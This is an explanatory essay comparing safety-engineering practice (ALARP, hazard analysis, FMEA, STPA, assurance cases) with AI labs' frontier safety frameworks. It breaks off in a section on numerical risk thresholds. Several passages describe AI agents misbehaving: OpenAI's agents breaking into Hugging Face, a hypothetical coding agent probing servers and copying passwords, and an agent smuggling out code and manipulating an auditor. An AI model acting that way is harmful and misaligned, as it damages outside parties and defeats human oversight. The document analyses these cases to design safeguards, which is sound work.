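# How machine learning researchers received safety engineers' critiques of AI lab risk practice

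## How safety engineers work and how AI labs manage risk

Safety engineers try to keep machines, industrial plants and software from harming people. Their field developed in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and defence, where one failure can kill hundreds and a regulator normally has to approve a system before it goes into service. System safety is the discipline within the field that finds and controls the ways a whole system, including its people and setting, can cause harm. Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system meets a safety claim. Since 2023, specialists in both have argued that AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, manage severe risks without the methods those older industries rely on. The labs have meanwhile written their own procedures, known as frontier safety frameworks.

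Safety engineers usually work on systems that were designed part by part, so they can ask what each part is for and how it fails. Machine learning researchers work on learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from a written design, and they rely mostly on experiments to find out what those systems do.

Some people belong to both groups, so the labels "engineer" and "researcher" describe where an argument comes from better than they describe what a particular person knows. Heidy Khlaaf, a systems safety engineer and a critic of the labs' methods, earlier led the safety evaluation of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International call themselves outsiders to AI, yet each published on the assurance of AI software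 as early as 1988. By their own account, they were also among the first to propose structured safety cases.

### Hazard, risk and what remains

A hazard is a potential source of harm. For an autopilot, one hazard is an uncommanded pitch down, in which the aircraft's nose drops without anyone commanding it. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The same pitch down carries less risk at cruising altitude, where the pilots have time to recover, than on final approach.

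Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures are in place. AI labs also use the idea, though not always the term. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to analyse the "leftover risk" from each threat after accounting for its safeguards.

In Britain, engineers usually have to reduce residual risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a mine, the Court of Appeal weighed the money, time and trouble a precaution takes against the risk it would remove. An employer may leave the precaution out only if these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An aircraft maker would therefore have to fit a second altitude sensor that costs little and removes much of the risk, but probably would not have to redesign the whole tail to remove a small part of the remaining risk.

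The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's safety regulator, applies ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") between two limits. It treats risks above the upper limit as unacceptable in all but exceptional cases, and it normally asks for no further reduction of risks below the lower one. ALARP does not itself set numerical limits. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the regulator's approach to a public inquiry into nuclear safety, and they regard the choice of limits as social and political, since it depends on who bears the risk and who benefits.

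The two groups also use the word "safety" differently. AI researchers apply it to a wide range of harms. Engineers of critical systems use it for harm a system may do to its surroundings, and use "security" for harm the surroundings may do to the system. In this older usage, the theft of a model is a security problem, and any harm the stolen model then does to other people is a safety problem.

### From environment to assurance case in eight steps

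Bloomfield and Rushby reduce the engineering of critical systems to eight steps, which they describe as simplified. An autopilot shows how each one works.

1. Engineers describe the environment. For an autopilot this means the aircraft and its aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors and how often they fail, and the people and other systems it deals with. Trained pilots will operate it, which rules out many kinds of misuse that a product for the general public would have to survive.

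2. They write the system requirements, which state what the autopilot must achieve and leave open how. In altitude-hold mode, it must keep the aircraft's altitude within a certain range.

3. They carry out a hazard analysis, a systematic search for conditions that could lead to harm. The search covers the environment and the requirements together, because a harmless function in one setting may be dangerous in another. Uncommanded pitch down would come out of this search. Nuclear engineers also fix a "design basis", the worst external events a plant has to withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami.

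4. They write safety requirements, which constrain the system and set acceptable failure rates. A common form in aviation is that a failure should not occur in the entire life of all aircraft of one type; a numerical form is a probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would accumulate 90 million hours and at that rate could expect 0.09 such failures. Civil aviation adds a structural rule, that no single fault may bring about a catastrophe.

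5. They validate the requirements by asking whether these remove or reduce every hazard on the list. Each remedy can bring a new hazard with it. If engineers add a fire suppression system to the electronics bay that houses the autopilot, they have to consider what happens when that system fails or goes off by mistake. They repeat the analysis until the list stops changing.

6. They write the system specification, which describes how the autopilot works: which sensors it reads, how it turns an altitude error into a movement of the control surfaces, when it hands control back. An engineer who notices a dangerous circumstance at this stage reports it to the systems engineers, and validation starts again.

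7. They build the autopilot and verify it, which means establishing that the specification and the finished product satisfy the safety requirements. The everyday methods are code review, testing and static analysis, the examination of code without running it. A guard may help here. This is a separate, simpler component that checks another component's behaviour and blocks unsafe actions, for example by cutting off the autopilot when it commands too steep a dive. The more critical the system, the more independent its verifiers have to be from its developers.

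8. They assemble an assurance case, of which the safety case is the older form: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The case supports the decision to put the aircraft into commercial service. It has to deliver a judgement of how safe the autopilot is and another of how much confidence that judgement deserves. An assessor who is 95% confident expects to be wrong one time in twenty.

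Engineers care so much about the middle of this list because of past accidents. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that software met its specification, even though the verification methods are elementary and slow. They trace the failures to requirements validation, and often from there to the environment, the requirements or the hazard analysis. Their example is MCAS, the flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which twice pushed an aircraft into a fatal dive after one faulty sensor gave it a wrong reading. The developers had not dealt properly with the likelihood and consequences of that fault.

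### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a lab's published policy for severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea, and Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.

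Most frameworks centre on a promise that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the lab will have certain protections in place. The level of ability at which the promise takes effect is called a capability threshold. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's count contain such thresholds. All twelve include safeguards on deployment, nine state conditions for halting deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development.

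OpenAI, for example, tracks its models' abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI self-improvement. For each area, it first writes a threat model, an account of how the ability could lead to severe harm, and then sets thresholds called High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.

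Evaluations then show whether a model has reached a threshold. According to *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), OpenAI starts with automated tests that serve as proxies for the dangerous ability. A high score leads to a closer look, which may include laboratory studies or red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful behaviour out of the model.

The result determines the safeguards. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a Critical model, the same commitment applies during development, whether or not the company plans a release. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. The safeguards range from filters on user requests to protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that training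 produces). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* groups them by stage, with sandboxes (closed computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse after release.

Astra, an OpenAI model, went through the whole sequence. In August 2026 the company reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. After more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached it. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that designation. With suitable tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026)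 put the overhead of the company's new protective monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

For each threshold, Anthropic's policy now lists the safeguards the company plans to adopt, alongside more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to adopt on its own. The company also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it describes threats, evidence, safeguards and remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk.

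One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns the automation of AI research. It is met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one year. If a normal year multiplies "effective scale" (computing power and algorithmic efficiency) by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81.

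Deciding whether a model or a company has reached such a threshold takes judgement. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a share-offering document of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic declared that this threshold had been met, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both judgements can be true. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

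The frameworks change often. Anthropic's current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reached version 2 in April 2025, and Constantin reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting it. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal requirements in California and the European Union, but the company still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Google DeepMind had reached version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework by December 2025. The other companies on METR's list are Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. The frameworks began as a voluntary practice, but California's SB 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* credits the frameworks with laying a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

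### The two processes side by side

| Engineering step | For an autopilot | In a frontier safety framework | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Aircraft, weather, sensors, crew | Threat models for a few routes to catastrophe | Differs |
| System requirements | Hold altitude within a range | No counterpart; a general-purpose model has no fixed job | Differs |
| Hazard analysis | Systematic search before and during design | A short list of severe threats, from which the lab derives its thresholds | Differs |
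| Safety requirements | Maximum failure rates; no catastrophe from a single fault | Capability thresholds paired with safeguards | Differs |
| Requirements validation | Check that the requirements cover every hazard, then repeat | In places, an argument that the threat models suffice | Partly alike |
| System specification | How the autopilot computes each command | No counterpart; training produces the behaviour | Differs |
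| Implementation and verification | Reviews, analysis, tests, guards | Evaluations, red-teaming, filters, monitoring | Partly alike |
| Assurance case | Supports permission to fly | Risk Reports and similar documents support the lab's own decision | Partly alike |

Safety engineers and AI labs differ most in where they start. Engineers building an autopilot start with the job it has to do and ask how doing it could hurt someone. A lab starts with a model that can do many things and asks whether any of them is on a list of catastrophes. As a result, they measure different things. Engineers use failure rates, which describe how often a system goes wrong in use, while labs use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. A model can be far above a threshold and never cause an accident, or well below it and cause many small ones.

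Some of this follows from the technology. Bloomfield and Rushby, who also fault the frameworks themselves, accept that any learned system is hard to specify and verify, because nobody knows in detail how it works in a given instance. General-purpose models also go into products that the models' developers have not seen, so the steps from environment to requirements validation fall largely to whoever builds the product.

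Some of Anthropic's practices partly resemble safety engineering. Anthropic calls the filters around its models "classifier guards", and in 2024 it described them as one layer of a defence in depth, a phrase that safety engineers also use. But these filters are themselves machine learning models, whereas engineers want a guard simple enough to verify thoroughly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is closer to engineering practice in its layout. Its chapter on misalignment, the possibility that a model acts on goals its developers did not intend, presents an argument in eight numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations. One claim is that the threat modelling is sufficient, which an engineer would check at requirements validation. According to the contents list, that claim takes up about two pages in a chapter of more than sixty.

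Safety engineers and AI labs also get approval from different sources. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies whole aircraft and approves software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

### What can happen to a critique

A safety engineer who criticises this arrangement might, for example, ask a lab to carry out a hazard analysis before it trains a new model. The response to such criticism can take one of five forms.

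- Adoption: the lab does the analysis and lets the findings alter its plans.
- Rewording: the lab takes over the term while changing what it requires, for instance by giving the name "hazard analysis" to a set of tests on the finished model.
- Reasoned rejection: the lab declines and explains why, perhaps because the possible uses are too many to search in advance.
- Dismissal without reasons: somebody at the lab remarks that the critic does not understand AI, and leaves it there.
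- Silence: nobody replies.

The same critique can draw several of these responses at once, because labs and the people in them differ. Rewording is the hardest to identify, because it looks like adoption until someone compares the requirements. It isn't always a fault, since a method made for aircraft may need changes before it is useful for a language model. The changed version should be judged by whether it still does what the critic wanted.

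A change that follows a critique may have nothing to do with it. Four kinds of evidence help to settle the matter:

- Citation: the lab or researcher names the critic, or at least the engineering tradition.
- Stated reason: the explanation given for the change matches the critic's argument.
- Timing: the change came after the critique, and soon enough for a connection to be plausible.
- Alternative cause: a new law, an accident, a rival's policy or the lab's own experience may explain the change better.

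If a lab cites a critique and gives a matching reason for a change, that is strong evidence that the critique influenced it. Timing alone is very weak evidence, because critics have published steadily since 2023 and almost any change will come after something they wrote. Stated reasons also need some caution, since a company may prefer to present a concession as its own discovery. But they can also credit outsiders, as when Anthropic (2026) attributes a clearer definition of its AI research threshold to comments from unnamed readers.

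OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It attributes the concept to other safety-critical industries, including aviation and nuclear power, so safety engineering deserves credit for the idea. But recent events at OpenAI are a more likely explanation for the timing than any critic's paper. In July, the company's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and by the start of September it had its first Critical model.

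Silence is the easiest response to misread. Most papers in any field get no public reply, and some researchers may never have seen a given critique. Others may have read it and agreed, or argued about it in internal documents. Company lawyers may discourage public answers whatever the staff think. Silence is some evidence of what researchers thought when the critic put the point directly to the people responsible, and those people had an occasion to reply and answered comparable points from someone else. Bloomfield and Rushby's paper meets part of that standard, since it appeared in the proceedings of a November 2024 conference in Berkeley devoted to frontier safety frameworks. If a paper circulated only among railway or nuclear specialists, a lack of replies would be very weak evidence of what machine learning researchers thought of its argument.

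## Safety as a property of the whole system, and the search for hazards

Safety engineers' most basic complaint about AI labs is that they test the wrong thing. Labs mostly test models, but the engineers hold that only a system in use can be safe or unsafe.

### Why testing a model is not enough

Bloomfield and Rushby build the complaint from a few premises. Applied to a chatbot on a hospital ward, the reasoning runs like this:

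1. Harm happens to something outside the software, such as a patient, a power grid or another company's data.
2. A hazard therefore depends on the setting. If a chatbot gives a wrong drug dose to a novelist, nobody gets hurt. The same answer could kill a patient on the ward.
3. The setting includes people and organisations as well as equipment. Whether the wrong dose reaches the patient depends on whether a nurse checks it, how busy the ward is, and what the hospital's other software does with unusual doses.
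4. A test of the model alone leaves all of this out, so it cannot show that the chatbot is safe to use on the ward.

Bloomfield and Rushby see some value in model tests, just as aircraft makers want good metal for any part and expect disciplined coding and thorough testing of any software. But they think most discussion of AI assurance stays at this general level and never considers a particular setting and its hazards. They also warn against defining the system too narrowly. An AI service includes users who do things nobody planned for and the infrastructure that delivers updates. Their example is CrowdStrike, the security company whose faulty update crashed computers around the world in 2024.

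A test of a model by itself can show that the model lacks a dangerous capability. If a model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, it cannot do so in any setting. Capability thresholds rest on this reasoning, which is sound as long as the testers elicited everything the model could do. But the reasoning covers only the dangers on the lab's list, and it no longer applies once a model passes the threshold. The lab then has to argue that its safeguards are adequate, and these (filters, monitors, staff who respond to alerts) are parts of a system.

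The principle has met little open resistance. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which Yoshua Bengio edited for the Seoul summit of May 2024, already described safety as a system property. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome this but object to the report's exclusion of "narrow" AI, the kind that companies build for one particular product. The report excluded it for lack of time, although general-purpose models increasingly go into the same products.

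### What the critics found in the frameworks

When engineers cannot get strong assurance for one component, they normally add another to compensate. This may be a guard or a second version of the component, developed by a separate team for comparison with the first. Several such layers make up a defence in depth. A guard can be fairly crude. The protection system of a nuclear plant measures a few things, such as temperature, pressure and flow, and shuts the reactor down when they leave a safe range. Its designers do not need a detailed model of what is happening in the core.

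In December 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby reported that none of the corporate or national frameworks they had examined mentioned guards, independent duplicates or defence in depth. They found only red-teaming and similar tests, which they consider weak evidence, and corrections to the model itself, such as fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). They write that this "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse". Fine-tuning puts the refusal to do harm in the same network as the ability to do it, so a user may defeat the only protection with a single trick.

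The finding was probably too broad as a description of the whole industry. Bloomfield and Rushby do not name the frameworks they examined, and Anthropic was already describing its filters as part of a defence in depth that year, though the filters were not guards in the engineers' sense.

Bloomfield and Rushby found one exception, Guaranteed Safe AI, a research proposal with an associated programme at the British funding agency ARIA. It combines a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier, but it covers only three of their eight engineering steps. It leaves out hazard analysis, requirements validation and the assurance case, which they regard as the hardest steps and the most likely to go wrong.

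In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) go further and accuse the labs of changing what "safety" means. They say the labs use the word for alignment (a model acting as people intend) or for limits on dangerous capabilities, instead of the engineers' older meaning. They object that a system can do exactly what its designers intended and still cause harm. For instance, a program that scores loan applications may follow its instructions perfectly and harm applicants because the instructions were bad.

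The critics compare AI models with aircraft, which regulators approve one design at a time rather than as a general class. Similarly, a model's good score on a set of puzzles is little evidence that a military command system containing the model is safe. The critics also expect the changed meaning of "safety" to cause practical harm. An official who hears that a model has passed "safety" tests may assume that it meets defence standards. And US Vice President JD Vance was able to dismiss safety as "hand-wringing" while calling for reliable power plants, which owe much of their reliability to safety engineering.

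The charge is fair about vocabulary, but it is weaker as a claim that the labs are worried about the wrong things. Khlaaf and Myers West treat many of the feared capabilities as speculative, and later events have counted heavily against that view. OpenAI's Astra reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in 2026. Hacking skills like Astra's are a potential source of harm almost anywhere with an internet connection, so they are a hazard by the engineers' own definition. The paper does allow that capability evaluations can be useful when combined with systematic thinking about safety. Khlaaf had combined the two at OpenAI three years earlier.

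### Models without a fixed setting

An obvious objection to all this is that a general-purpose model has no ward, cockpit or reactor to analyse, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept the difficulty. (Whether learning itself defeats the engineers' methods is a separate dispute.)

How well the objection holds depends on what the lab does with the model. When a lab runs a coding agent on its own computers, it knows the setting well because it chooses the agent's permissions, the monitoring and the staff. When it sells its own chatbot, it knows the product but has to guess who will use it. The setting is really unknown only when the lab supplies a bare model to other developers or publishes the weights.

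A lab can assume the worst: a hostile user, a dangerous application and a catastrophic result. Bloomfield and Rushby think the companies' promises at Seoul do roughly this, but they complain that nobody explained how the companies picked the applications and hazards. They would like labs to work through representative uses as well, in detail and with all eight steps. One reason is that rare failures add up at scale. If a chatbot gave seriously harmful advice once in a million conversations, and held 100 million conversations a day, there would be 100 cases a day, none of which would appear on a list of catastrophes.

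### FMEA and STPA

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from the 1940s, is one of the two methods of hazard analysis that come up most often in the debate about AI. Analysts list everything a component has to do and ask how each function could fail. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to get a "risk priority number" of up to 1,000. They deal with the failures with the highest numbers first. For example, a filter that should block instructions for making explosives might sometimes miss them in Welsh. If analysts scored this failure 9 for severity, 4 for likelihood and 7 for difficulty of detection, its risk priority number would be 9 × 4 × 7 = 252.

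Because FMEA goes through a system part by part, it tends to miss accidents in which every part did its job. In the early 2000s the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed a different account of accidents, which treats safety as a problem of control. Leveson and John Thomas later turned it into System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which engineers have since used in aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight. It has four steps:

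1. The analysts list the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back. A controller may be a program, a person or a whole department.
3. They take each command, or "control action", and look for ways in which it could be unsafe. It might be missing when someone needs it, cause harm when someone gives it, come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or last for the wrong length of time.
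4. They ask why each unsafe control action might happen. The answers, called loss scenarios, become the basis for new safety requirements.

### A coding agent with network access

A lab might run a coding agent on its own machines and give it internet access so that it can download software packages.

The loss to avoid is an outside organisation losing data or control of its computers. OpenAI's agents caused a similar loss at Hugging Face in July 2026, so the example is plausible. The hazard is a state in which the agent can run commands on machines unrelated to its task. The corresponding constraint is that the agent must never be able to run commands on such machines.

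In the control structure, a network gateway limits which addresses the agent can reach. A monitoring program reads the agent's logs and alerts an on-call engineer, who can cut off the network. That control action could be unsafe in all four ways.

| The engineer's action | How it could lead to harm |
|---|---|
| Does not cut off the network | The agent is probing another company's server, and nothing stops it |
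| Cuts it off | The agent is halfway through repairing a public server, which stays exposed |
| Cuts it off too late | The agent has already copied a password from the other company |
| Restores it too soon | The copied password still works when the agent comes back online |

The analysts then ask why, say, the cut-off came late. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 30-minute alert delay in its analysis of a typical lab. Suppose the alert takes that long here. An agent that issues a command every five seconds can issue 360 before the alert arrives, even though the monitor works as specified and the engineer responds at once. The gateway lets through only permitted addresses, but one of these belongs to a package server with a security flaw, which the agent uses to get further. No part of the lab's own safeguards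 has broken down, so an FMEA of those safeguards might well find nothing.

The scenario leads to new requirements. The gateway might have to hold any unusual connection until the monitor has cleared it, and someone should measure how long the whole cut-off takes. Testing the model's hacking skills would also help estimate how much damage the model could do with 360 commands, but it would not measure the delay.

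### What the trials have found

Researchers have tried these methods on AI, but the evidence is uneven. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) is the main source on whether people in the industry want them. It reports interviews with 30 people at six companies, held between June and August 2022. All of them worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. The interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then about ten minutes discussing it.

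The interviewees strongly agreed that such methods would give their work a useful structure. Many liked that STPA starts from people and what they stand to lose. But they wondered how either method would work for a system with no defined use, such as a large language model. One researcher had found it very hard to get people to write down a model of an entire machine learning system. A product manager thought companies would have to "hire an entirely new type of person" and change what they reward engineers for.

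None of the 30 interviewees had expertise in safety engineering, and after 15 minutes on each method they could offer only first impressions. The interviews are decent evidence that people inside these companies did not immediately reject the methods. They provide little evidence about whether the methods work or about the attitudes of the people who train the models.

Most research on whether the methods carry over to learned systems has studied machines with a defined job. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed 31 papers, most of them about vehicles, ships and robots. STPA appeared to work well, often in combination with another method. However, 29 of the papers modelled only the system in operation. Qi and colleagues see this as a gap, because a failure may originate in the training data or the training process.

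*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to a wider range of technology: a simple statistical model that warns Dutch doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian system that learns to set insulin doses, and the text-to-image models that some artists use for storyboards. For the sepsis model, the lead author relied on a meeting with its developers and a published paper. The insulin analysis drew on eight months of monthly meetings with two researchers, and the storyboard analysis on eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

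All four steps worked on all three systems, though the analysts had to adapt them. They counted losses of privacy and creativity alongside injuries. Some components' roles depended on the organisation using them. The sepsis model normally advises the doctor, but if a hospital makes its use compulsory, the model in effect controls what the doctor does. The analysts also found a type of loss scenario that older uses of STPA seldom had to consider, in which retraining or an update changes what a model can do without matching changes to the safeguards.

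The sepsis model illustrates why safety is a property of the whole system. The model could show acceptable accuracy when tested by itself, yet a baby could still die because a doctor trusted or misread an imperfect alert. The storyboard analysis bears on the problem of general-purpose models. "Use of the demo" proved too vague a boundary, since it was unclear which hazards anyone inside it could control. Once the analysts narrowed it to making and publishing one storyboard, they could identify the artist's prompt, the safety filter and the decision to publish as points of control. This supports Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to work through representative uses. But the lead author did most of the analysis, the researchers did not compare STPA with another method, and none of the three systems was an AI agent of the kind that labs now worry about.

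In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) analysed an agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to smuggle out its code. The analysis built on another team's published sketch of a safety case for the agent. The sketch comes from AI control, a field whose researchers look for safeguards that would hold even if a model were trying to get round them. Mylius began with six losses and 18 hazards, focused on the theft of code, and traced four unsafe control actions to their causes. In one scenario, security staff lack the authority to shut the agent down against the wishes of research managers. In another, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve malicious work. In a third, a memory reset is faulty and there is no check that the memory has gone.

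Mylius argues that addressing these factors would strengthen the safety case. But the sketch was never meant to be complete, which made it easy to criticize. Mylius also worked entirely from documents and accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same problems.

Carlucci and colleagues analysed an imaginary lab built from regulations and the published policies of real labs. They combined STPA with two other methods, one that checks an early plan for missing controllers and feedback, and one that examines how ordinary variation in daily work can weaken safeguards. The public material was fairly detailed on access controls, sandboxes, monitoring and code review, but had much less detail on who is in charge. In it, the researchers found nobody assigned to four functions, including incident reporting and the authority to pause a deployment. They found someone who could expand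 a deployment, but nobody who could cut one back.

The study stresses that a gap in the published policies may not be a gap in practice. Because the lab it describes is a composite, the gaps also may not apply to every company. Anthropic, for example, says publicly who decides whether a risk assessment is adequate. Still, this study and Mylius's both found organisational weaknesses that no test of a model could have revealed. Neither can show whether the labs' own staff had already thought of them.

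Companies might also object that STPA is slow, that it takes a lot of staff time, and that they have nobody who knows how to do it. Mylius responds with a pilot at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of the company's services. They found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the judgement was made in hindsight and concerns ordinary services rather than frontier models.

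Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, agree with earlier studies that hazard analysis takes too long for fast-moving software teams and that developers often lack the expertise for it. They propose using language models for much of the analysis. They tested this on an app that recommends hiking trails, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to help list 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. The search for hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. They then merged the hazards into 50, with a human supervising.

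Some of the 50 possible hazards were useful surprises, such as the app sending hikers into ecologically sensitive areas. Others, like the lack of a central dashboard, were missing features more than dangers. Hong and colleagues present this as an illustration in a position paper, and they had no expert's list to compare it with. They show that a language model makes it very easy to generate possible hazards. Deciding which ones matter still takes expertise that developers lack.

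*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a language model tool that itself performs STPA. The tool's hazards include a report released with unresolved errors and a tampered system description that steers the whole analysis.

None of these studies compared a team using STPA with a team using a lab's normal threat modelling, with the same model and deadline. That would be the most useful trial, and in practice only a lab could run it.

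### OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex

OpenAI had tried hazard analysis on one of its own products before most of this work appeared. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced Codex, reported some findings from a hazard analysis and cited Leveson's work on risk. Its authors hoped to encourage detailed impact analysis as a norm in major machine learning projects. A year later, *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) set out the full method.

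The team assessing Codex started with the model's capabilities, which they admit may look like the wrong order. Engineers who assess a conventional system already know roughly what it can do and how it tends to fail, but nobody knew this about Codex. In tests, Codex could keep track of two or three related variables, struggled with four or more, and could not correctly write programs in which several processes run at once. The team used these results to estimate how likely each hazard was.

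For the hazard analysis, they treated Codex as a service that customers reach over the internet. They searched six groups of hazard sources, from particular applications and alignment to legal oversight and economic effects. They also defined four kinds of loss, because the standard categories did not cover harms such as discrimination or manipulation. They rated each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The combination determined who had to act. A rating of 2B meant the company should stop operations and fix the problem immediately, while 2C left the decision to upper management.

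The paper gives three simplified examples:

| Hazard | Rating before controls | Some of the controls | Rating after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex writes biased code, for instance code that assumes only two genders | 2B | Usage policies, blocked completions, better data | 2C |
| Codex adds further defects to code that already has a bug | 2B | Automatic code analysis, targeted training | 2C |
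| Someone uses Codex to help build weapons or aerospace systems | 1E | Rate limits, limits on the functions it generates | 3E |

Two of the three would still have needed a decision from upper management after the controls were in place. The ratings also relied on judgement, because the team did not always have the data to calculate probabilities. Khlaaf and colleagues call it an open question how much each control would reduce the risk. They recommend using the ALARP principle to choose among controls.

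OpenAI's later Preparedness Framework resembles this method in that it begins with what a model can do, matches safeguards to the danger, and leaves the final decision to senior people. But it starts from a short list of severe threats, whereas the Codex team searched widely and included everyday harms such as bias and faulty code. It also uses capability thresholds instead of rating each hazard for severity and probability, as the Codex team did. Mylius reviewed several companies' frameworks and found workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. The review covered OpenAI's 2024 document, but that document's successor still centres on three tracked areas.

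In its published framework, OpenAI seems to have kept the capability testing and dropped most of the hazard analysis that Khlaaf's team had built on it. Staff may well use a similar analysis internally, or deal with everyday harms through other procedures. It is also unclear whether the framework's focus on capabilities came from the Codex work, since METR had introduced the general idea of such frameworks.

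### How far practice had followed by 2026

Regulators and major developers now largely accept, at least in words, that safety is a property of the whole system. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems, and the major developers publish "system cards" as well as "model cards", as *From Silos to Systems* points out. It is hard to find a lab that openly argues that testing a model is enough.

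Practice has changed most in the protective layers around the model. OpenAI now applies such layers at every stage from research to release, and Carlucci and colleagues found that the labs' public material documents them best. AI control researchers have developed something close to what safety engineers call a guard, in which a weaker but trusted model checks a stronger model's work. This only partly adopts the engineers' approach, because a language model cannot be verified as thoroughly as a simple guard.

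The critics probably don't deserve the credit for this change. The labs had strong reasons of their own, because their models were passing capability thresholds and their agents had started to break into other people's computers. AI control also grew out of AI safety researchers' worries about models that scheme against their developers, a different starting point from Bloomfield and Rushby's.

The labs have moved much less on the search for hazards. Anthropic briefly argues that its threat modelling is sufficient, which is a step towards requirements validation, but readers cannot check that argument against a systematic list of hazards. Critics have mostly received no response on this point. The doubts about cost and undefined uses come from interviewees and the researchers who ran the trials, and no lab seems to have published a reasoned case against hazard analysis.

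The cost argument is also weaker than it looks. Mylius proposed a pilot in which one or two people would analyse a single threat model and compare their findings with the company's existing list. People who already worked in system safety would need a few weeks of training. The expense would be trivial for a frontier lab, but no one seems to have published results from such a pilot.

Interest is growing outside the labs. Carlucci and colleagues presented their work at a 2026 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) and *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) both cite Mylius's study.

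## The dispute over numerical limits on risk

Once a hazard analysis has listed what could go wrong, engineers have to decide how unlikely each event must be before anyone uses the system. In aviation and nuclear power, that limit is usually a number. Since 2023, critics have asked AI labs for numerical limits too, but the labs have mostly offered capability thresholds.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

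One capability threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A risk threshold would instead set the probability of such an attack above which somebody has to act, for example one in 10,000 a year.

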